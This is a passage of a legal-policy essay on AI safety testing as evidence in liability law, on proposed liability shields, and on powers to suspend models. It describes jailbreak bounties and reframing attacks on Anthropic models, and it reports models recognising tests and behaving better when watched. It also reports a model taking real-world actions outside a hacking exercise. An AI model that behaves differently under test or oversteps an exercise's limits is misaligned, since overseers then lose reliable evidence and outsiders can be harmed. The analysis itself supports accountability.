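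On either reading, the defence protects developers from very little, because the Act mostly forbids deliberate wrongdoing. For example, it bans a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and one built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Red teams mostly find unintended flaws, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice whenever someone asks in verse, which would not violate the Act. The defence would be useful if testing revealed that one team had deliberately built something the Act forbids.

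The Act also contains a rebuttable presumption that the defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The presumption is probably left over from an earlier draft that imposed such a duty on developers of high-risk systems.

Two other provisions probably help developers more. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes it and documents the repair. A defendant is also not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, even if the defendant should have foreseen that use. This defence is much broader than the misuse defence in ordinary product liability law, but it applies only to cases under the Act.

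### The Colorado presumption

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have imposed the duty that Texas law lacks. Developers of AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems. If a developer gave its customers the required documentation and made the required disclosures, courts would have presumed that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted that presumption by showing, for instance, that the developer had ignored a test in which its system rejected qualified women.

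The 2024 law also offered a red-teaming defence, with stricter conditions than the one in Texas. The developer had to fix the violation as well as find it, and had to be following NIST's framework or a comparable one. This design is better because a company cannot claim the defence if it ignores the test results.

Colorado never put the law into practice. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. xAI then challenged it as unconstitutional, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that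 the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It also limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Developers in Colorado will therefore have less reason to prove that they tested well, and the limit on liability will encourage them to define their systems' intended uses narrowly.

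### Proposals to shield developers

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers much more than a presumption. Filed in February 2026, it would have freed a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

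Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill. There is a respectable case for some shield of this kind. Courts have not yet decided how much testing is enough, so a careful developer cannot know whether a jury will accept its tests, and insurers find it hard to price that risk. With a shield, the developer would know what it had to do to be protected. Accepting European or federal rules as a substitute would also spare it from writing a different protocol for every state.

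SB 3444 required too little of developers in return for its protection. A developer had to publish its protocol and test results, but careless testing would have lost it the protection only if the carelessness amounted to recklessness. The bill also protected developers only when the harm was enormous. If a developer negligently skipped a test and its model contributed to 99 deaths, the families could sue for negligence, but at 100 deaths they would have to prove recklessness.

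Supporters might answer that lawsuits do little to prevent disasters whose damages no company could pay. But a company like OpenAI could probably survive a $1 billion judgment, so the threat of one still gives it a reason to be careful.

Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models cause a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), and Illinois enacted the audit law instead.

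In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower liability shield in Congress, the RISE Act. It would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and update technical details of the model, including its known failures. Lummis argues that a trained professional can check the answer and should bear the responsibility. Her argument is more persuasive for a doctor with time to read the published details than for a patient who has no say in which model the doctor uses. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a nearly opposite bill, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either bill had passed.

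A federal law or lawsuit could override the state duties, which is a more immediate threat to them. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws likely targets. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If Congress overrides the state laws without creating a comparable duty, developers could stop publishing their tests.

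### What the EU's Code of Practice is worth

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can do this. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, independent outside evaluators in most cases, and prompt reports of serious incidents. Providers have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

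The Code is voluntary, but the Act lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard will create a presumption that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act. Signing does help if the Commission later sets a fine, because the Commission must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account. A provider that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

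The Code does not bind a judge hearing an injury claim, but the claimant can cite a departure from it as evidence of poor practice, and the developer can cite compliance as evidence of care. The Code's safety chapter concentrates on large-scale risks, so it will be more useful in a lawsuit over a cyberattack than in one over bad advice about a household appliance.

### The new Product Liability Directive

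Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It expressly covers software and AI, which ends most of the argument over whether software is a product. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that victims can also claim for psychological harm, which matters for people who say a chatbot damaged their mental health.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU originally gave the date as 9 December but corrected it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A model already on sale stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. Developers replace their best models every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most of the models people use.

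The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. That would be very hard for someone suing over a model whose test results only the developer holds. Once the claimant shows a plausible case, the court can therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

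- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, most naturally with good test records.

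Courts assessing a defect must consider product recalls and other safety interventions by authorities. A withdrawal under the AI Act could therefore become evidence in an injury claim. An export order like the one of June 2026 would be more doubtful evidence, since the US government issued it to keep a technology from foreign users rather than to protect consumers.

The Directive keeps a defence for developers if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the older directive, the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. A developer therefore cannot create the defence by refusing to test, so the Directive gives developers less reason to avoid testing than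 American punitive damages do. A red-team report describing the flaw will normally defeat the defence, and so will a published paper describing a test that would have found it. Member states may exclude the defence for some products.

Misuse has a limited effect on the developer's liability. A victim's own fault can reduce the award, but if a defect and a third party's act together caused the harm, the developer still owes the victim the full amount. A person hurt by an attacker who used a defective model could therefore claim full compensation from the developer, which could then try to recover some of it from the attacker.

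Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, but in June Jones Day (2026) counted draft bills in only about a third of them. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, predicts that procedural rules will differ between countries. These include disclosure rules, so a victim may get a red-team report more easily in one country than in another.

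### One injury in three places

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in March 2027 why her old gas boiler will not light. It tells her to bypass a safety valve, she does, and the explosion burns her badly. The chatbot's developer, a large American company, released the model in February. Before the release, its red team had found similar advice in 4 of 200 conversations about gas appliances. The company then retrained the model and found no such advice in another 200 conversations, but these covered only modern boilers.

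If she lives in Texas, the governance act will not help either side much. Nobody intended to hurt her, so the attorney general has no case and the company does not need the red-teaming defence. Her claim would fall under ordinary Texas law. To prove a design defect, she would have to show that a safer alternative design existed, and the company's records might contain one, such as a classifier it tried and rejected. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the danger, but no such standard exists for chatbots. If the jury finds her more than 50% responsible for her injury because she touched the valve, she gets nothing.

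In California, SB 53 would be just as irrelevant, because one burned person is not a catastrophe and the company's framework need not mention boilers. She could sue for negligence, relying mainly on the company's failure to retest old boilers, while the company would rely mainly on the retraining. She could also claim a design defect, and the company would then have to justify its design. A 2025 California law prevents the company from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Her own fault would reduce the award but not eliminate it.

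In an EU country that has adopted the new rules, she would not have to show that anyone was careless. The company would probably argue that the chatbot gave her information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. It could cite *Krone* (2021), where the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. She has the better argument, because this software's function is to produce answers, and ignoring them would exempt chatbots from most of a directive that expressly covers AI.

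The court could then order the company to hand over both rounds of red-teaming. The first round would show that the flaw could be discovered, so the defence based on scientific knowledge would fail. Although the retraining would be useful to the company in California, here it would matter only if it had made the product safe enough.

If a claimant's country has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, she cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. The judge must interpret the older national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the claimant may have a separate claim against the state for the delay.

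## What is a safety test worth as evidence when its results are disputed?

The company in the boiler example would probably tell a jury that its second round of tests found no dangerous advice in 200 conversations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first round found only 4 bad answers in 200. If the retraining had changed nothing and the four bad answers had fallen at random among all 400 conversations, all four would still have been in the first round about one time in 16.

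### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For the 200 boiler conversations it is 1.5%, not far below the 2% of the first round.

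An attacker's attempts differ from these trials because the attacker studies each refusal, changes the wording and tries again, so later attempts are more likely to work than the first. Once a method succeeds, other people can copy it, and the safeguard may fail against it nearly every time until the developer fixes the problem.

Hours of skilled effort are therefore a better measure than the number of attempts. UL, an American certification company, rates some safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sets a similar standard for the company's cyber classifiers, which it expects to hold up for several days against top red-teamers.

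### The record behind Fable 5

Anthropic chose offensive tasks for its testers, such as writing ransomware or exploiting a flaw, that its older models could usually complete. This was good design because when an attack failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Jailbreaks for single answers and some multi-step work, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
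| Public bounty hunters | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty hunters | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks |

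The private bounty gives the clearest result. If the attempts were independent, 2,000 failures in a row would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.15%. At that rate, someone with 1,000 tries would still have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most of the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty were probably quick guesses, since Anthropic estimates that they took around 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each on average. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, spent five days adapting one strategy to the launch version of the safeguards and got a working exploit. The bounty hunters also had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker may be able to do both.

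Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with all of this and with Amazon's report. One success proves that a bypass exists, however many other attempts failed, but not how much harm the bypass could do. The record supports Anthropic less on whether it should have expected something like Amazon's finding. Both successes in the public bounty came on simpler tasks that defenders also perform, and both depended partly on reframing the request. Amazon's researchers did much the same when they asked Fable 5 to fix code instead of reviewing it.

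Both sides could use the UK institute's result. Its testers made quick progress, but they warned that they had adapted their methods to an unfamiliar setting and that the time and effort they spent did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model, and a claimant would ask why the company did not wait for them to finish.

Commerce's order of 12 June is poor evidence about the safeguards because the letter contained no technical details. The retest by CAISI, the department's testing centre, could be much better evidence, but the public knows of its favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards only through Anthropic. If CAISI did praise the old safeguards, the retest weakens the case for the June order more than it supports the need for the new classifier. Lutnick's public statement confirms the approval but doesn't include the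 test results. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### When a model recognises the test

Running more trials cannot correct a test in which the model behaves differently than it does in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in about 0.95% of trials, less than a fifth of the true rate, whether they ran a thousand trials or a million.

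Anthropic says that Mythos 5 shows a significant rate of awareness of being tested and does not always mention it in its written reasoning, so testers cannot find every case by reading that reasoning. They can also look for the pattern inside the model associated with being tested, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic ran such experiments, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

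Test awareness probably weakens the evidence on Fable 5's classifiers only slightly, because they can block a request whether or not the main model has recognised a test. It matters much more when testers want to know how a model behaves while working alone. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and the cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models could be better trained or better at recognising tests. Clean transcripts fit both explanations, so a developer that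 offered the improvement as proof of care would need further evidence that it came from training.

A bad test result can also overstate a model's danger. In four earlier incidents, the people running a cybersecurity test told Claude that it was in a simulation, but its environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A model that treats a real network as a simulation may attack it more freely than it would in ordinary use.

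### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A judge has more reason to trust a developer's conclusion if someone outside the company has checked it. On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its check of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

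In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of harm from misalignment was low, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

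In court, Anthropic would quote the agreement, but the rest of the material would give a claimant the stronger case on reasonable care, which depends on whether a company had good grounds for its belief as well as on whether the belief was true. An argument based on a model's limited ability also stops holding once models become more capable. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone, so it relied partly on the trend from earlier models (METR (2026)).

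The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Readers, however, can't check much of what evaluators see through this deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

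*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a good argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a less persuasive reason to ignore the October review, which did not favour Anthropic.

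A company's statement that it found no further incidents is only as reliable as its search, and preparing for outside checks has also exposed a gap in Anthropic's. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. It found a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, because the first search had left out some of those transcripts (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

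### Getting a test result before a jury

Most jurors will need an expert to explain a red-team report. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking, among other things, whether the method is testable, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists accept it.

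Red-teaming has no settled error rate, but judges may apply these factors flexibly to practical expertise. An expert could probably tell a jury that 2,000 attempted attacks on Fable 5 failed and explain how hard the testers tried. The same expert would have more trouble testifying that an attack therefore has less than a 0.15% chance of success, because that figure assumes that the attempts were independent and that real attackers resemble the testers.

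The tested system may also no longer exist by the time of the trial. Developers change classifiers and hidden instructions between model releases, and Anthropic describes some of its Fable 5 results as a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June. An expert who runs the old prompts a year later may be testing a different system. Once a developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it should preserve the version involved, since a federal judge can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to keep.

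Anthropic could not easily use its own announcement to prove what CAISI concluded, because the announcement would be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. A report by CAISI itself might be admissible under the exception for findings from official investigations, unless the other side showed that the report was untrustworthy.

### When the developer fixes the problem afterwards

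Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a claimant from using a later fix to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, defendants might delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

Suppose a thief had used Amazon's technique on 11 June to break into a hospital's computers. Under Rule 407, the hospital could not use Anthropic's new classifier to prove that the old one was inadequate, because Anthropic trained the new one after the break-in. If the thief had instead used a related technique in August, the rule would not apply, because the new classifier would have come before the injury. Developers update safeguards so often that the same fix will regularly come after one victim's injury but before another's.

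Even the June victim could use the classifier for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if Anthropic disputed it. If Anthropic argued that nobody could have blocked the technique, the hospital could reply that the new classifier nearly always blocks it. Anthropic would do better to accept that a block was possible and argue that the block would have stopped too much legitimate work, though some judges might treat that as disputing feasibility too.

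The hospital might also argue that the government forced the fix. In *O'Dell v. Hercules* (1990), a federal appeals court recognised an exception for measures required by a government authority, because a company doesn't need encouragement to do what it is already required to do. Lutnick's letter required a licence, not a classifier, which favours Anthropic. But officials had made clear that they wanted the bypass closed before they lifted the controls.

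Tests run after an accident get less protection than repairs. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), another appeals court allowed evidence of stress tests the manufacturer ran after a crash, because testing a part does not by itself make it safer. By the same reasoning, a jury might see Anthropic's tests of the old classifier without hearing about the new one. California's state courts go further. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that its version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, so a claimant suing there on that basis could use the new classifier as evidence that the old design was defective.

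### Who has to hand over their tests

Parties to a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other before trial, so a developer will normally have to produce its red-team reports. It cannot withhold them entirely just because they contain trade secrets, although a judge can restrict who sees them. The passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's published work could therefore reach a claimant's lawyers and experts.

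Some companies ask a law firm to commission sensitive tests, hoping that legal privilege will protect the results. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them, so a company may be able to keep a lawyer's advice about a jailbreak secret but not the jailbreak's existence. Work-product protection is separate and covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Routine testing before a release rarely qualifies, and a developer would find this protection especially hard to claim for tests it has promised in the framework SB 53 requires.

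Capital One also tried to withhold a report, after hackers stole data on about 100 million people in 2019. Its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and shared the report widely. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020 because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. Sharing is a risk for AI developers too, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government generally loses the privilege against everyone else.

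Claimants also run tests, and *Tremblay v. OpenAI* concerned what they must disclose. A group of authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and their complaint included ChatGPT's summaries of their books. OpenAI wanted all the prompts the authors' lawyers had tried, including those that had produced nothing useful. In June 2024, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to disclose the prompts. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order in August, holding that the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT and so had the strongest form of work-product protection. OpenAI was entitled only to the material behind the examples in the complaint.

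The ruling protects a lawyer's freedom to investigate, but it can leave the total number of attempts undisclosed. Five harmful answers in 10 attempts would then look the same in a complaint as five in 10,000. If the claimant relies on an expert at trial, that expert must disclose the data they considered, including failed attempts. A careful lawyer may therefore experiment first and then give the expert a new test to run. OpenAI could respond with its own tests, and the judge could ask both sides' experts how they chose their prompts.

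### When a claim about testing is itself the violation

A developer can be liable for describing its tests misleadingly even if its model has hurt nobody. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what large developers say about catastrophic risk and about following their own frameworks. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would easily cover the error Anthropic corrected on 25 June, when it changed the misalignment risk in its system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

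*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more serious correction. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had published in February. Even excellent test results for a classifier prove nothing about conversations it never screened, so the good-faith exemption would depend on what the company had done in February to check that the filters were on.

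The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that rating against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. *Fortune* reported that the company had no definitive test for that ability and had relied on substitute measures, whose results suggested that the model lacked it.

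California's attorney general declined to tell *Fortune* whether the state was investigating, and no enforcement action appears to have become public by early December. The Midas Project's reading of the framework was reasonable, but a court might well excuse a company for following a different reasonable reading. However, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, and always resolving such doubts in the developer's favour would reward unclear drafting.

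Consumer law covers ordinary advertising. The FTC, which is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it expects a company to have evidence before making a factual claim. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text, because the detector had been trained mainly on academic writing, and Workado settled. A developer would face the same problem if it tested a safeguard on one kind of attack and advertised it as protection against all of them.

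In 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, and it denied that this was misleading. To support such a figure with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the formula for tests that find no failures.

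A court might dismiss the phrase "strong safeguards" as sales talk because it is so vague. Anthropic was more specific on 12 June, when it said tests had shown that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. The system card compares Fable 5 mostly with Anthropic's own models, so the company would also need results for competitors' models to support the whole claim.

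Investors in a listed company such as Alphabet can also sue over misleading statements about safety tests. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money as a result. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that false statements and half-truths can violate this rule, but pure silence cannot. A company that fails a red-team test is therefore less exposed to these suits if it publishes no test results than if it publishes only the tests it passed.

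Calling a statement an opinion gives limited legal protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a company's registration statement for a share offering, the court explained that an opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. By the same reasoning, a developer that says "We believe our model is safe" may imply that the model has been tested.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a statement that was literally true but close to misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

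## What safeguards should a power to suspend models have?

Officials will often have to decide whether to suspend a model while people are still arguing about the test results. A law that gives them this power must specify how sure they need to be and what happens if they are wrong.

Under a sensible law, a credible preliminary finding would be enough for a short suspension, but an extension would require much stronger proof. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, and the authority estimates that, if the report is right, leaving the model online will do $50 million of harm a day. Shutting it down costs its users $10 million a day, so a shutdown is worthwhile if the report has more than a 20% chance of being right. After a few weeks, customers have missed deadlines and the cost has risen to $30 million a day, which raises the break-even point to 60%. By then the authority has also had time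 to run tests, so it has less excuse for relying on a guess.

### Grounding an aircraft

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. The agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

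Chinese and European regulators grounded the plane within two days of the second crash. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to say it was safe, and the FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the plane. The FAA grounded it the next day, after satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

The FAA can issue an emergency order without notice, but it must then begin a proceeding immediately, and those the order targets can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX covered every US airline that flew the plane, but allowed flights without passengers to places where airlines could store or repair their aircraft. The order had no end date and lasted 20 months, during which the FAA published its proposed fixes for public comment. Boeing later agreed to pay airlines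 $1.77 billion in a settlement with the Justice Department.

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, but no rule required it to act at a particular level of risk. It had also let Boeing employees do much of the original certification work. An AI law could repeat both mistakes if it gave officials a broad power to suspend models, set no level of risk at which they must use it, and relied on the developer's tests.

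### A recall that the government lost

Carmakers can contest a recall much more thoroughly. If a company refuses to recall its cars, the US government has to prove the defect in court. In 1983, it sued General Motors over 1.1 million X-cars, a family of compact models from 1980, because it believed their rear wheels could lock during braking and cause a skid. GM saw the government's evidence and answered it with its own. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for GM in 1987, partly because the government had not shown that X-cars skidded more than comparable cars. An appeals court upheld the ruling the next year.

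Anthropic made much the same argument about Fable 5, that other models could find the same flaws, but no judge ruled on it. The X-car procedure would be far too slow for a dangerous model, though. The cars stayed on the road throughout the case, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before the judgment.

US drug law has a faster power that still leaves room to protect the product's users. The health secretary can immediately suspend an approved drug as an "imminent hazard", and the maker then gets a prompt hearing. The only known use was in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Because stopping abruptly could also endanger patients, Secretary Joseph Califano gave doctors about 90 days to move them to other treatments. That is a long time to leave a hazard on the market, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A hospital that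 has built its record-keeping on a model may need a few days to switch to an older one, even if users the provider doesn't know lose access at once.

### Where software differs

Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks of the June order, whereas the 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service. An order suspending a hosted model should therefore state which test the developer must pass to have the order lifted, and the authority should be ready to run that test within days.

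Approval is also less informative for a hosted model than for an aircraft, because the FAA approves a fixed design, while a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon. Attackers also look for ways around a model's repaired safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise with a faulty aircraft sensor.

Copying is the more serious problem. Regulators knew where every 737 MAX was, and nobody could build another overnight, but no order can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, because refusing to allow release is still fully effective before the weights are out.

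Accident investigators also publish what they find so that other pilots can learn from it. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the details from the public for a while. But that risk doesn't justify withholding them from the developer, who needs them to fix the flaw.

### What Anthropic asked for

Days before the June order, Amodei called for a suspension power over his own industry, based on the FAA, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that failed, but the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security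 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under OpenAI's plan the outside evaluator cannot block a deployment.

Anthropic (2026) detailed possible safeguards in its *Advanced AI Framework*, mostly as options for legislators to combine. Under the narrowest option, the agency would need either a listed violation, such as a missing risk report, or a finding in the developer's or evaluator's assessment that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The agency's own view of the risk would not be enough. It would then have to ask a court to order the measure. If catastrophe were imminent, it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

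These limits would probably have prevented the June order, which followed a report from Amazon but no formal evaluation. They might also prevent a justified order. Developers would hire their own evaluators and publish risk reports every six months, so if a serious jailbreak appeared in the third month, the agency might have no finding to rely on. Legislators could solve this by letting the agency commission an urgent independent test and act on the result.

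In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but asked for a wider power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his proposal that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. He wants a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The wider power makes sense because a model can do damage before release, as the break-ins during testing showed. But customers and journalists cannot examine an unreleased model, so they would struggle to judge whether an order against it was fair. Amodei also proposes placing evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access employees have, which would partly address this problem.

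### Approval before release

Under a full approval system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under a suspension power the government normally has to show that the model is dangerous. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which developers would need permission to train a model, release its weights or open an API. They believe such a system could survive a free-speech challenge but would require a new statute from Congress. In their view, the largest obstacle is that agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

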